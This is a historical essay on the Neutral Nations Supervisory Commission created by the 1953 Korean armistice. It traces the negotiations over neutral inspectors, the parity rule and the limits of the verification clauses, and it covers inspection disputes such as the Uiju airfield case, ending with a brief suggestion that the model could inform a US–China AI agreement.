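# The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission in Korea and Third-Party Verification Between Adversaries

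## Why the Korean War truce was given neutral inspectors

The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission (NNSC) is a body of officers from states that stayed out of the Korean War. The two sides of that war set it up in their armistice agreement of 27 July 1953, chiefly to check that neither used the truce to bring in more troops and weapons. The southern side chose Sweden and Switzerland as members, and the northern side chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. Inspections lasted less than three years, though a few Swedish and Swiss officers still keep the commission going at Panmunjom, the village where the armistice talks ended. The commission was based on the idea that enemies who will not admit each other's inspectors may admit inspectors from other countries. The United States and China could consider the same approach for any agreement on artificial intelligence.

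### The war and the fear of a rearmed truce

Korea had been a Japanese colony since 1910. When Japan surrendered in August 1945, Soviet troops disarmed its forces north of the 38th parallel and American troops did so to the south. Everyone expected the line to be temporary, but by September 1948 each half had its own state. North Korean troops crossed the parallel on 25 June 1950, and sixteen members of the United Nations gave the South military support. Their forces advanced to the Chinese border, where the Chinese People's Volunteers entered the war and drove them back. As Zala, Steiner and Bär recount in *Die Schweiz und die NNSC* (2023), an edition of Swiss diplomatic papers, the last two years of fighting brought heavy losses on both sides but hardly moved the front. Truce talks opened on 10 July 1951.

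A United Nations paper on Korea lists three military commanders as the parties to the armistice. One headed the United Nations Command (UNC), which the United States led. The other two, on the northern side, headed North Korea's army and the Chinese volunteers. South Korea is not on the list. Its army fought under the UNC, but its president, Syngman Rhee, still wanted a free Korea and opposed the truce. In the summer of 1953, his government would offer only not to obstruct it.

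Nobody knew how long a truce would last, and each side had reason to fear that the other would use the time to strengthen its forces. According to the US Army's history of the talks, which Korean War Online reproduces, the UNC was worried about air power, where it had an advantage it wanted to preserve. In November 1951 General Matthew Ridgway, the UNC's commander, warned Washington that northern air power was growing. Northern aircraft had begun to challenge his south of the Ch'ongch'on River, and from permanent bases in North Korea they could threaten Japan in a war with the Soviet Union. The northern side's fears have to be inferred from its demands. It wanted all foreign troops out of Korea, and when the UNC refused to discuss that, it proposed that no forces or weapons enter the country at all. This would have had nearly the same effect on the UNC's army, which was supplied from overseas,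 because losses and departures would eventually have left only the Korean troops.

"Checking" such a promise can mean several things, which a lease that forbids dogs can illustrate. *Verification* is gathering and assessing evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement, as when the letting agent inspects the flat every quarter. *Fact-finding* is establishing what happened, without ruling on whether it broke the agreement, as when the agent reports that a dog slept there on four nights in March. *Adjudication* is making that ruling, as when a court decides whether putting up a sister's dog counts as keeping a dog. The landlord and tenant can agree that the dog stayed there and still disagree about whether that broke the lease.

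### From unlimited access to a "referee"

On 30 June 1951 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff instructed Ridgway to obtain free and unlimited access to all of Korea for an armistice commission and its observers. By early October he had come to think this a mistake. His telegram *The Commander in Chief, Far East (Ridgway) to the Joint Chiefs* called "unlimited inspection" "neither necessary nor desirable". The UNC needed to detect a build-up large enough to endanger its forces, and observers at selected ports and airfields could do that. A right to enter any unit or depot would add little. The enemy would have the same right, and its inspectors would use it to gather intelligence. Each of their visits could also start a quarrel.

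Ridgway proposed to open by asking for joint teams, still made up of officers from the two armies, at ports of entry and communication centres, with freedom to move along the main routes. He would also ask for full observation of the demilitarized zone and reconnaissance flights over all Korea, though he would give up the flights if he had to. On 23 October the Joint Chiefs approved the opening position but kept for themselves the decision on any retreat from it.

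Some in Washington doubted that inspection was worth insisting on. General Collins, the Army's Chief of Staff, and his deputy, General Bolte, thought that sufficient military power in the region would deter a new attack, and that inspectors might not. Ridgway replied that the United States had demanded inspection in its dealings with the Soviet Union since the atomic energy talks of 1946, and that dropping the demand in Korea would have harmful consequences later. He estimated that forty joint teams could cover the country, and he wanted authority to break off the talks if the northern side refused. His superiors told him that if the talks were broken off, the Communists must be the ones to do it.

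When the delegations took up the subject on 27 November, the northern delegate, Nam Il, offered five principles, none of which limited reinforcement. He argued the next day that observers were therefore "entirely unnecessary", as they would have nothing to observe. Admiral Joy, for the UNC, continued to demand limits and inspection to back them. Ridgway reported on 1 December that Nam Il had called two of the UNC's principles unreasonable.

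Two days later the northern side made a concession, though not the one the UNC had been pushing for. It added two principles to its five. Under the first, neither side would introduce forces, weapons or ammunition into Korea "under any pretext". Under the second, the two sides would invite "nations neutral in the Korean war" to form a supervisory organ, which would inspect agreed ports of entry behind the lines. According to the written answers that Ridgway forwarded to Washington, the northern side would not let a commission of the two armies work behind either battle line because it regarded that as interference in internal affairs. It would therefore accept neutral officers there, but not American ones.

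The northern negotiator, General Lee, gave more details of the plan when the UNC's delegates questioned him. In Ridgway's account, the neutral organ was "a referee" that would work alongside the joint Military Armistice Commission (MAC), take orders from nobody and follow only the armistice text. Unlike a referee, however, it would not adjudicate; it would only inspect and report its findings to the MAC. Lee said that any nation not directly taking part in the fighting would qualify, whether or not it belonged to the United Nations, and that Poland, Czechoslovakia, Switzerland, Sweden and Denmark would all be acceptable.

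The proposal caught the UNC unprepared. Joy and his staff expected the northern side to evade any inspection behind its lines and concluded, somewhat cynically, that neutrals might serve as well as a joint commission. Ridgway wanted to refuse outright any neutral body outside the MAC's authority. On 7 December the Joint Chiefs decided that the UNC could accept neutral observers if both sides agreed on the countries and the teams answered to the MAC. President Truman objected to letting the enemy rebuild the roads and railways that the UNC had bombed at such expense, but he gave in, and on 12 December the UNC included neutral teams in its own offer.

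A change in how the neutral nations would be chosen drew little notice in these days. In its written answers, the northern side had referred to a single list of neutral nations, which both sides would agree on and then invite jointly. On 13 December John Hickerson of the State Department told the Swiss minister in Washington that there would be four or six countries and that each side would name half, though the other side could still object to a name. A member from a joint list, called an independent member from here on, owes its seat to both rivals. The commission would instead consist entirely of nominated members, each of which owed its seat to one side.

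### The Soviet Union as a neutral

The UNC named Switzerland, Sweden and Norway. In February 1952 the northern side named Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union.

By Lee's December test, the Soviet Union had a case for being considered neutral, because officially it was not fighting. But it was also the northern side's great supporter, and Kim Il Sung had thanked Stalin the previous October for Russian help to his forces. The UNC rejected the Soviet nomination but had trouble saying why. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Soviet's Nomination As "Neutral"*, a northern spokesman at a meeting on 3 March accepted the refusal itself but insisted on "logical reasons" for it. If "neutral" meant only that a country's troops had stayed out of the fighting, the UNC needed some other ground for objecting to the Soviet Union, and most other grounds would also have counted against Poland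 and Czechoslovakia.

By April, a draft public statement in the State Department (1952) papers listed three open questions: airfields, Soviet membership of the commission and the fate of prisoners of war. Ridgway authorised his staff officers to say that the UNC "can never accept the USSR" on the commission and that the northern side had created this obstacle needlessly. On 28 April Joy offered to settle all three questions together. The UNC would stop demanding limits on airfield repair if the northern side dropped the Soviet Union as a proposed member and accepted that no prisoner should go home against his will. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the session records that Joy called the offer "final and irrevocable" and that Nam Il could not see how it helped. In a statement on 7 May, President Truman endorsed the offer without qualification (Truman Library, 1952).

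Hopes for the offer had been low because it required the northern side to yield on two points and the UNC on one, but it partly worked. A later chapter of the Army's history on Korean War Online says that airfields and Soviet membership disappeared as issues, while the prisoner question remained and held up the armistice for another year. In May the two sides settled on two nominees each, with Norway dropped to match the removal of the Soviet Union. The UNC had asked for inspection largely to keep the northern air force from growing, but it gave up the rule on airfields to keep the Soviet Union off the commission. The commission would still watch for combat aircraft arriving in Korea, but it would have no authority over the runways they used.

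### What "neutral" meant

Paragraph 37 of the armistice defined a neutral nation as one whose combat forces had not taken part in the hostilities in Korea. All four members of the commission met this definition. It covered only past conduct in that war, so a government could arm one side, speak for it and belong to its camp, and still count as neutral.

Lawyers use "neutrality" in a narrower sense, to mean a legal status that carries duties. According to Rudolf Bindschedler, head of the Swiss foreign ministry's legal service, the first duty is not to intervene in hostilities in favour of one party. Switzerland claims this status permanently, in peacetime as well as in war. Sweden followed neutrality as a policy, which it was free to change. Poland and Czechoslovakia could claim at most the position of any state that has not joined a particular war.

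The nominees divide differently if the test is non-alignment, meaning membership in neither Cold War camp. Sweden and Switzerland had joined no alliance, while the northern side's two nominees were firmly in the Soviet camp. Switzerland's claim to non-alignment was still open to dispute. Zala and colleagues judge that the country had in practice become fully part of the Western order, and a member of the Swiss government said in August 1952 that the Russians did not recognise it as neutral.

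Inspectors must judge impartially, which means being willing to find against the side that chose them. A country's legal status or foreign policy does not guarantee this, and in 1952 none of the four nominated countries had yet had a chance to show it. The Swiss foreign minister, Max Petitpierre, was sure that the northern nominees never would. "We are the real neutrals," he told his colleagues, "the others only satellites." His remark was not impartial, though he was probably right that the northern nominees were satellites.

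The quarrel resumed in April 1953, before the commission existed, when the UNC proposed Switzerland as custodian of prisoners who refused to go home. The northern side answered that Switzerland no longer counted as neutral because the UNC had nominated it to the commission. According to a State Department (1953) telegram, the UNC's delegate replied that commission members had a duty to behave as neutrals and represented neither side. The northern side's argument would have disqualified all four countries nominated to the commission, while the UNC's would have left it no reason to keep out the Soviet Union.

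### The Swiss and Swedish conditions

The Swiss government agreed in principle on 17 December 1951, four days after Hickerson's approach, but worried about the decision for the next eighteen months. When the Americans invited it to send a future inspector to Washington for technical talks, it instead sent its military attaché, who was already there, so that no one could accuse a Swiss inspector of taking orders from one of the belligerents. Sweden, Norway and Switzerland met the Americans there in the second half of May 1952. The three governments submitted their questions about the draft armistice of 28 April in the *Memorandum on the Neutral Nations' Supervisory Commission and its Inspection Teams* (1952), and the UNC's replies reached the Swiss that summer.

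The replies did not remove the doubts. In a paper of 22 August 1952, Petitpierre's ministry wrote that Switzerland and Sweden would in fact be "the 'neutrals' of the United Nations" and the other two "the 'neutrals' of the Communists". The commission would be subordinate to the MAC and would serve mainly as a symbol of good will. It would watch troops arrive but not leave, so it would have to take the parties' word for half of every rotation. Because Polish and Czechoslovak officers would never confirm a violation by the northern side, the commission could agree only on violations by the UNC. One minister asked whether both sides might jointly designate the neutrals after all. Petitpierre answered that this would reopen a clause the two sides had settled only after endless negotiation.

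He still recommended acceptance, because the clauses on neutral supervision were central to the armistice. If the neutrals backed out, it might collapse and world opinion would blame them. The Swedish government agreed, and its envoy, Paul Mohn, was in Bern that August to work out a common position. Neither Sweden nor Switzerland intended to pay for the mission.

The Swiss could not change the text, so they put their own reading of it on record. In a memorandum that their legation gave the State Department on 14 April 1953, they declared that Switzerland could not regard itself as the agent of the belligerent that had named it. They said it would act for both parties as "an independent and impartial member", and that the commission would work only if all four delegations saw their task that way.

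In the rest of the memorandum, the Swiss asked how anyone would watch the Yalu frontier and the coast between the ports of entry. They wanted three weeks' notice instead of ten days, as much independence as possible in transport and communications, and diplomatic status for the members. They also wanted the commission to report as a body, with majority and minority versions if the members disagreed and one or two reports if they tied. Earlier drafts had also warned that the commission might agree only on violations by the United Nations. The Swiss minister in Washington had that sentence removed the day before delivery to avoid offending Poland and Czechoslovakia.

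The United States expressly recognized Swiss neutrality only in June 1953, in the talks about a separate commission for prisoners of war, after the Swiss had sent the governments concerned a note on 9 June. One minister called it the first such recognition by the United States. On 13 June the Swiss government agreed to serve on both commissions. It was the last of the invited states to accept. Sweden had already accepted on the understanding that circumstances would not change.

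On 10 July Bindschedler, still not satisfied, advised Petitpierre that foreign inspectors would be exercising public authority on South Korean soil, which international law allows only with the consent of the government concerned. He added that helping to carry out a truce against the will of one belligerent would mean taking sides, and so breach neutrality. Petitpierre objected in the margin that South Korea's sovereignty over the foreign armies on its territory existed "in theory, but not in fact", and that its government had said it would not oppose the armistice. The delegates signed at Panmunjom on 27 July, but South Korea, where half of the commission's inspection posts would stand, did not sign. The commission first met on 1 August.

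## What the armistice text let the commission do

"The World and Japan" Database reproduces all 63 paragraphs of the armistice as *Agreement between the Commander-in-Chief, United Nations Command, on the one hand* (1953). Paragraphs 36 to 50 set up the commission, and paragraph 13 contains the two promises it was to check. In its report to the United Nations, the UNC described the agreement's safeguards as "reasonable assurances against renewal of the aggression". How much the commission could add to those assurances depended on seemingly minor details, such as who had to be present before it could act.

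### Man for man, piece for piece

Under paragraph 13(c), each side promised to send no reinforcements to Korea, but it could replace soldiers at the end of a tour, man for man. Neither side could bring in more than 35,000 people this way in a calendar month, and the total it had brought in since the truce began could never exceed the total it had taken out. If 50,000 soldiers left in August and 35,000 arrived, that side could still bring in 15,000 replacements in later months.

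These limits applied only to movements. The text did not require either side to declare how many troops or weapons it had in Korea when the truce began. To know in 1955 whether an army had grown since July 1953, the inspectors would have had to count every arrival and departure in between, and missing a single trainload would have made every later total wrong. The limits did not cover soldiers recruited inside Korea, because nobody had "introduced" them into the country, so both Korean armies were free to grow.

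Paragraph 13(d) applied the same idea to combat aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons and ammunition. A side could replace what it had lost, worn out or used up during the truce, piece for piece, with items "of the same effectiveness and the same type". It had to report every incoming shipment and explain what had happened to the items being replaced. The paragraph did not cover lorries, fuel, radios or weapons made in Korean factories.

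Judging a weapon's effectiveness is harder than counting pieces. If a side wrote off a jet built in 1950 and brought in the latest version, with the same name but a better engine, an inspector would have to examine the engine to know whether the rule had been kept. Paragraph 42(c) required the teams to inspect closely enough to make sure that no reinforcements were arriving, but it did not authorise them to examine "any secret designs or characteristics". The drafters did not say who would decide what was secret. In practice the jet's owner would decide, and could prevent inspection of the feature that made the replacement unlawful. The drafters also made no provision for types that had gone out of production, which nobody could lawfully replace once stocks ran out.

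After the signing, the MAC filled in some details in agreements collected in the United Nations Command's *Index to Agreements Subsequent to the Signing of the Armistice Agreement* (2017). On 28 September 1953, the MAC gave each side 72 hours to report troop movements and ten days to report weapons shipments. Inspectors could miss a shipment reported that late, so port authorities also had to give the teams advance information, though the rule set no minimum notice. Two months later, the MAC defined "combat aircraft" as reconnaissance aircraft, aircraft that coordinated air attacks, and any aircraft designed to deliver weapons, whether or not it carried them at the time. The index lists no definition of "same type" or "same effectiveness".

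### Ten ports and twenty teams

Rotating troops and replacement weapons could enter Korea only through ten "ports of entry", five in the south (Inchon, Taegu, Pusan, Kangnung and Kunsan) and five in the north (Sinuiju, Chongjin, Hungnam, Manpo and Sinanju). Jonsson (2006) notes in *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* that these included airports and railway stations. Each port had a fixed team of inspectors. Rotating troops also had to leave through these ports, and the teams were to supervise "the rotation of units and personnel", which seems to cover departures as well as arrivals. If so, this met the Swiss complaint of 1952 that the inspectors would see soldiers arrive but not leave. Soldiers returning from leave or coming on temporary duty did not have to use the ports, but they counted towards the running total.

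The Swiss had also asked who would watch the Yalu frontier and the coast between the ports, which the fixed teams would not cover. Jonsson reports that Sven Grafström, who led the Swedish delegation in 1953, thought effective control would need at least a hundred or so inspection sites on both sides instead of five. The gap probably mattered more in the north. The UNC's overseas supplies needed large harbours, so most had to land at Pusan or Inchon, where inspectors were stationed. The northern side had a land frontier with China and could avoid the inspectors by using a different crossing.

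Ten mobile teams covered everything beyond the ports, waiting near the commission's headquarters at Panmunjom until someone reported a violation. The commission could send out no more than half of them at a time at the request of one side's senior officer on the MAC, so neither side could tie up the whole reserve. The two senior officers could agree to reduce the number of teams, fixed or mobile.

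The teams took orders only from the commission but depended on the two armies for almost everything else. Under paragraph 40(b), the commander on each side provided the drivers, interpreters, communications staff and equipment that teams needed in his territory. The commission could bring its own people if they came from the four member countries. Poland and Czechoslovakia did so, which is why each sent about 300 people, while Switzerland sent 96 and Sweden 75, according to Jonsson. In October 1953 the MAC also decided that each side would pay for the members from the two countries it had nominated and for any team working in its territory. This spared Sweden and Switzerland an expense they had never intended to cover. The UNC therefore paid for a Swiss officer's stay in Panmunjom, and the northern side paid when he went north on an inspection.

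### Equal numbers at every level

The rule that most shaped the commission's work was in paragraph 37, which let the commission act whenever equal numbers of each side's nominees were present. It could act with two members from each side or one from each, but not with two from one side and one from the other. If the Polish member fell ill and his alternate could not come, either the Swedish or the Swiss member would have to leave before the others could decide anything.

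This is a *parity rule*, which gives each side the same number of nominees so that neither can be outvoted. The text has no voting rule for the commission, but parity means it makes little difference whether decisions need a majority or unanimity. A majority of four is three, so at least one vote must come from each pair. If only two members attend, both must agree. In either case, no decision can pass if both of one side's nominees oppose it, and a pair that expects to lose an argument can prevent a decision by staying away.

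The bodies above and below the commission had the same arrangement. The one exception was the separate body that the armistice set up for prisoners who refused to go home.

| Body | From the UNC or its nominees | From the northern side or its nominees | Way to break a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-team of inspectors | at least 1 | at least 1 | none |
| Inspection team | at least 2 | at least 2 | none |
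| The commission | 2 | 2 | none |
| MAC | 5 | 5 | none, and no chairman |
| Prisoner commission | 2 | 2 | India, as fifth member |

The prisoner commission had the same four countries as members, with India as chairman and umpire, and decided by majority vote. The two sides had signed its terms on 8 June, seven weeks before the armistice, so they already knew how to provide for a tie-breaker. Jonsson reports that James Lee, a former adviser to the UNC side of the MAC, later complained that the supervisory commission had no referee for its own decisions. Paragraph 42(b) let the commission adopt its own rules of procedure, so in principle it could have created one, but that would also have needed votes from both pairs of members.

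The two sides probably would not have agreed to any inspectors unless each could nominate an equal number of commission members. Neither would have opened its ports to a body in which the other's nominees had a majority, and they would have accepted a fifth member with a casting vote only if both trusted it.

### A complaint from start to finish

Suppose in the spring of 1954 the UNC's radar picks up jets landing at a northern airfield that is not one of the five northern ports. The UNC believes they came from outside Korea. If it is right, the northern side has violated paragraph 13(d) by using the wrong airfield, even if each jet replaces one that was lost. If the jets are not replacements, that is a second violation. The UNC's claim must pass through eight stages, and it can be blocked at any of them except the first.

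Paragraph 28 allows the senior United Nations Command officer on the Military Armistice Commission to ask for an inspection on his own authority. He must name a place outside the demilitarized zone where a violation has been reported, but the text does not require him to show his evidence or consult the northern side.

The request goes to the commission, which must investigate "without delay" under paragraph 42(f). But only the commission can dispatch a team, and it can act only with equal numbers from each side present. The Polish and Czechoslovak members can therefore block an investigation by staying away, voting against it, or declining to supply their half of the team, without which it is not a team under paragraph 40(b). When such a case arose over Uiju airfield in October 1953, they argued that one side was entitled to reject a mobile team. Jonsson calls this a clear violation of the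 armistice, and the words "without delay" support him, but nobody had the authority to overrule the Polish and Czechoslovak members.

Paragraph 13(g) gives the team "full convenience of movement" from the commission's headquarters to the place of a reported violation. This is weaker than the "complete freedom of movement" that inspectors have inside the demilitarized zone, and it comes with no deadline. Since the northern side provides the transport, it can delay the team by claiming that a bridge is broken or that vehicles are short. Even a short delay can be enough to hide a violation involving jets, because they can leave in minutes.

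The northern side can hold up the inspection at the airfield in several ways. The armistice gives the team a right to "special observations and inspections" at the place of the reported violation but does not mention hangars, logbooks or interviews with the ground crew. If the jets have been moved to a wood three kilometres away, the base commander can say the wood is a different place. The two armies wrote more careful rules for their own Joint Observer Teams, which investigated complaints inside the demilitarized zone. The 1955 version, in the United Nations Command index, gave officers from both sides an equal chance to collect facts and hear witnesses.

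Even if the team finds the jets on the runway, this proves very little, because the northern side can reply that the planes were already in Korea on 27 July 1953, and no inventory from that date exists to contradict it. The airfield's flight records might settle the question, but the team has no express right to see them. Serial numbers or manufacture dates might also help, unless the base commander declares them secret.

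The team must then report as a whole under paragraph 46. Individual members may also send their own reports, but these count as "informational only". If the Polish and Czechoslovak officers refuse to sign, the Swedish and Swiss officers can still report everything they saw, but not as the team's report. The Joint Observer Teams had a better procedure for this as well. Their officers first worked out which facts they agreed on, and then each half of the team wrote its own report with the agreed facts and its view of the disputed ones. The armistice had no equivalent for the neutral inspectors, although the Swiss had asked for majority and minority reports.

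The commission must then evaluate whatever the team has sent. Paragraph 47 forbids the MAC to take final action on a report until it has received this evaluation, presumably to protect both sides from a hasty decision based on raw notes. But the evaluation is due only "at the earliest practicable time", and a commission divided two against two may never produce one. If its members submitted two opposing evaluations, the UNC could argue that these met the requirement, and the northern side could answer that the commission had not yet given its evaluation. The text does not clearly support either reading.

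Suppose a northern nominee voted with the UNC's two nominees, and the supervisory commission reported by three votes to one that the jets flew in from abroad in March. The Military Armistice Commission (MAC) would still have to "determine" under paragraph 29 that a violation had occurred. The MAC has five officers from each side and no chairman, and it settles violations "through negotiations". The northern officers would therefore have to find against their own commanders.

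If the Military Armistice Commission (MAC) found that a violation had occurred, it would report it to the commanders of both sides, which was the last stage of a complaint. When the complaint was about jets brought into Korea, the commander who could remove them was the same one who had let them in.

If the northern side had accused the UNC, the Swedish and Swiss members could have blocked the process at the same points, and so could the UNC. But none of them could easily keep the facts from the other side, because the commission had to forward its teams' reports to the MAC at once, without waiting for translation or evaluation. The senior MAC officer of either side could also summon any inspector to explain a report, and any member of the commission could speak to any member of the MAC. The UNC would therefore soon know what the Swedish and Swiss officers had seen, although it might never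 have a finding that the northern side was bound to accept. This knowledge was of some use to a commander who wanted to know whether his enemy was rearming, but of much less use to a government that wanted to prove it to others.

### Who was to enforce the agreement

The armistice made the commission responsible for verification and left adjudication to the two armies. The commission could count soldiers, inspect weapons, investigate reports, tell the MAC what it concluded from the evidence and recommend changes to the armistice. It could not rule that a side had broken the agreement, turn back a ship, order a jet out of the country or punish anyone.

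Paragraph 17 made the signing commanders and their successors responsible for compliance and enforcement. Each was to make his own forces obey and, under paragraph 13(e), to punish those who did not. They were also to cooperate with one another and with the commission in upholding "both the letter and the spirit" of the agreement. These provisions could deal with a local officer who disobeyed orders, but the text provided no remedy for a violation that the high command had ordered.

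The armistice specified how one side could respond if the other broke its promise to withdraw. Paragraph 13(b) gave each side ten days to withdraw its forces from the other's rear areas and coastal islands. If one side failed to do so without an agreed reason, the other could take "any action which it deems necessary" for security and order. The rules on troops and weapons included no such right. If the northern side brought in jets, nothing in the armistice allowed the UNC to bring in an equal number.

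The armistice also gave a dissatisfied side no way to drop the rules on its own. Under paragraph 61 the commanders had to agree to any amendment, and under paragraph 62 the whole agreement remained in force until they replaced it or their governments reached a peace settlement. The armistice recommended that a political conference meet within three months to seek a settlement. It set no date for the commission to disband if the conference failed, and no procedure for a member country to leave. A side that was convinced of a violation but could not prove it through the MAC could only keep obeying the rules or break them itself. Jonsson judges that the UNC violated paragraphs 61 and 62 when it later suspended several other paragraphs.

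## Inspections and split votes, 1953 to 1956

The four delegations first met on 1 August 1953 and sent out their first teams eleven days later. According to the minutes in *Meeting of the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission* (2023), from Dodis, a Swiss research centre for diplomatic documents, they began by arguing about languages. The Polish member asked for Russian, and the Swedish member answered that English was the only European language in the armistice. They settled on Czech, Polish, English and French. Sweden and Switzerland wanted a new chairman every fortnight, while Poland wanted one every day.

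An inspector at a quiet port could not tell whether a side was bringing nothing into Korea or bringing things in somewhere else. The Swiss member overlooked this problem when he said he hoped for little work, because the less the commission had to do, the better the two sides would be keeping the armistice.

Friedrich Rihner, who led the Swiss delegation until December 1953, described the following days in a final report that Zala and colleagues print. The members argued for hours about whether inspectors could carry pistols (they decided against it), take photographs or use radios. Rihner thought a committee of Swiss officers could have finished in a quarter of the time. Then the Poles and Czechoslovaks suddenly agreed to everything. Rihner suspected they had been stalling until their baggage trains arrived, and wished they had asked for a few days' pause instead.

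On 12 August helicopters took the southern teams to their ports. The northern teams went by rail through bombed country at about 15 kilometres an hour, and some took eight days to arrive. One team's train stopped on a cratered plain with no station or huts in sight, and their hosts told them that this was Sinanju and that they should get off.

### What the inspectors saw

The four countries sent about 770 people, and many had little to do. Rihner kept 15 to 20 of his 95 men at headquarters, sent 35 to 40 to the ports, and had another 30 to 35 waiting at Panmunjom for mobile missions. The waiting men worried him most, and he organised language courses and trips to Seoul to keep them busy. Only four of the ten mobile teams went out before the end of 1953. The reserve of mobile teams was later cut to six on a Swiss proposal.

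The teams in the North had to give two hours' notice before an inspection, according to Urs Mueller-Lhotska, a Swiss colonel whose history of the mission Jonsson cites. The inspectors could not see original documents, so they compared each shipment with what the North Korean authorities had told them. At Manpo, on the Chinese border, they checked about four trains a week, and the contents always matched the announcement exactly. This was weak evidence of compliance, because the authorities chose which trains to announce. Sinuiju also had a little traffic, but Sinanju had none, so the team there could only "show the flag".

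Sven Grafström, the head of the Swedish delegation, visited Sinuiju in November 1953. His party of about thirty, including interpreters and liaison officers, inspected the railway station and found many boxes of apples. At a second station they found scrap metal. Grafström asked whether his party could walk across the Yalu bridge as tourists. His hosts refused twice, saying each time that it was a border. At a commission meeting, the Swedish delegate said that the teams in the North had "seen and heard nothing". According to a letter listed in Dodis' *Dossier CH-BAR#E2001E-01#1988/16#2723*, a Swiss officer reported in July 1954 that their work bordered on farce.

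The southern ports were much busier because the UNC was rotating a large overseas army through them and replacing its equipment. According to a Swedish defence forces textbook cited by Jonsson, the southern side reported quickly and "probably fairly". But in November 1953 Grafström called the UNC notoriously careless with its reports on combat material, and he found that its liaison officers worked badly with the teams. The Swedish and Swiss inspectors therefore had trouble understanding the figures even where they could watch the traffic.

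The two sides also reported in different ways. Dodis (1954) summarises a letter of 7 May 1954 in which the Swedish and Swiss members wanted the teams to have "the widest latitude" in checking material at the ports. They had been trying to get the same inspection routine adopted in both halves of the country, but they failed.

### The prisoner camps

The first mobile teams went south. On 20 August 1953 the northern side's senior officer on the MAC accused the UNC of obstructing northern Red Cross representatives in its prisoner-of-war camps, which would have violated the armistice. He asked for inspections at Koje-do, at Yongdungpo and at a camp by the Imjin River bridge. The Swiss had not expected this kind of mission and replaced some of their inspectors with officers who had legal training. Rihner writes that the teams left on 21 August, but Jonsson dates the request to 24 August.

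The inspectors had access this time, and Rihner called the American arrangements for transport and lodging exemplary, but the interviews were very slow. Interpreters had to translate each question into the other inspectors' languages, into English for the record and then into Chinese before a Chinese witness could answer. Meanwhile, the UNC made its own complaint about events in the same camps, and the same teams investigated that too.

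Two of the three teams could not agree on a report. The commission then argued over the evidence for days and split in the same way. The Polish and Czechoslovak members found the northern complaint fully justified, added further offences to it and rejected the UNC's complaint entirely. The Swedish and Swiss members rejected the northern complaint and upheld the UNC's, though they considered it minor. On 27 October the commission sent the MAC a report in two parts. The MAC filed it away, and Rihner summed up the result as "Nothing!"

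All four delegations had access to the same witnesses, so they disagreed about the facts and how serious they were. Rihner, who was there, blamed the Poles and Czechoslovaks. He said they had looked for anything that would incriminate the Americans and ignored or ruled out whatever might clear them. He may well have been right, but the Swedish and Swiss members also found for the side that had nominated them on both complaints. Rihner remarked that the same events can look different depending on the attitude one brings to them. He presumably meant this about his Polish and Czechoslovak colleagues, but the voting does not show that it applied only to them.

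### The airfield at Uiju

On 12 October 1953 the UNC asked for a mobile team to go to Uiju airfield, near the Chinese border. It had intelligence that the northern side had brought in crated jet fighters since the armistice. The Polish and Czechoslovak members claimed that a side could refuse a mobile team, and they questioned how such a shipment could have been possible. They also objected that the request referred to "Communists" instead of the Korean People's Army and the Chinese People's Volunteers. The UNC sent a corrected letter on 13 October. The commission expected its mobile teams to be ready to leave within two hours, but by Rihner's account this one left two days late.

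A Swiss major, Fred Bieri, chaired the team. According to Jonsson, it inspected the airfield but not the surrounding area and found no crated fighters. There were fighters at the base, however, so the question became when they had arrived. The Swiss member asked the base commander for the flight log, which might have shown this, but the commander refused at once. The Czechoslovak members then proposed a joint report stating that the fighters had already been there during the war. The Swedish and Swiss members would not sign it.

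Jonsson writes that no report reached the MAC. Rihner, who took part in the discussions, says that a joint report on the evidence was impossible, but he attached a copy of "a joint report with two different evaluations". Rihner's account is probably the better one. In either case, the MAC never received an agreed answer about the fighters.

The dispute over access became a dispute over facts because the team could not get the access it needed. The Swedish and Swiss members had good reason not to sign, since the Czechoslovak proposal would have had them certify something the commander had just prevented them from checking. But the UNC had not proved its charge either. The inspectors found no crates and did not see the log, which was consistent with smuggling but also with a commander who had smuggled nothing and did not want foreigners reading his records.

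The argument over when teams could go north continued. On 17 February 1954 the Swedish member asked the commission whether it should send mobile teams only if North Korea first admitted a violation. If so, he said, it might as well cancel the paragraph that provided for them. Zala and colleagues write that North Korea allowed no more investigations of its ports from that month. They may mean special investigations, since routine inspections were still taking place there in 1956.

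### How alike two aircraft had to be

The third dispute, in 1954, was over the rule that a replacement aircraft had to be of "the same effectiveness and the same type" as the one it replaced. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1954) described the dispute from the UNC's point of view in a memorandum of 11 June. General Hull, the UNC's commander, complained that the commission allowed a replacement only if it matched the old aircraft in type, model, series and even "sub-numeral designation".

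Under the strict reading of "same type", the UNC could not replace an American F-86F-25 fighter with an F-86F-30, even though the two designations differ only in production batch. A looser reading might allow any version of the F-86.

There is a case for each reading, because the looser one would let a side strengthen its air force with improved batches, while the strict one would shrink that force once the old batches went out of production. Hull said the rule would eventually reduce his air power "to the point of impotency", while northern air power kept increasing.

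The Swiss and Swedish members supported the strict reading. The Joint Chiefs thought these members might not understand combat aviation well enough. That is possible, but an inspector can also check an aircraft's full designation without expert knowledge. Under a looser rule, somebody would have had to judge whether two batches of aircraft were equally effective, and the teams had no right to examine secret designs.

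This dispute was over the meaning of the text, and it did not divide the commission in the usual way. The aircraft rule must have had support from both pairs of members, so the two countries that the UNC had chosen joined at least one of the northern side's nominees in a decision that hurt the UNC. In 1952 the Swiss foreign ministry had predicted that the commission would be able to agree only on violations by the UNC. Although the rule was not a finding of violation and applied equally to both sides on paper, it had no effect on a side that reported no incoming aircraft, and in 1956 the UNC was still complaining that the northern side's reports never mentioned any.

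The decision is also strong evidence, and the best there is, that the Swedish and Swiss members did not simply vote for the side that had nominated them. The prisoner-camp inquiry leaves open the possibility that they did.

### Who told the members how to vote

Rihner was certain that the Polish and Czechoslovak delegations were acting on orders. When an important decision came up, the vote had to wait until the next day. He had heard that their radio stations operated almost day and night. The port teams would report to Panmunjom and ask what to do, and Panmunjom would consult the capitals. Senior officers visited the teams and spoke to the Polish and Czechoslovak inspectors one at a time, and afterwards the inspectors were always less willing to compromise.

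The two delegations also insisted on word-for-word minutes of important discussions. When Rihner once moved to end a debate that clearly could not produce agreement, both delegations refused indignantly and spoke for about another hour each. The commission then sent the MAC separate reports, as he had originally suggested. He suspected that the speeches and minutes were meant for readers elsewhere.

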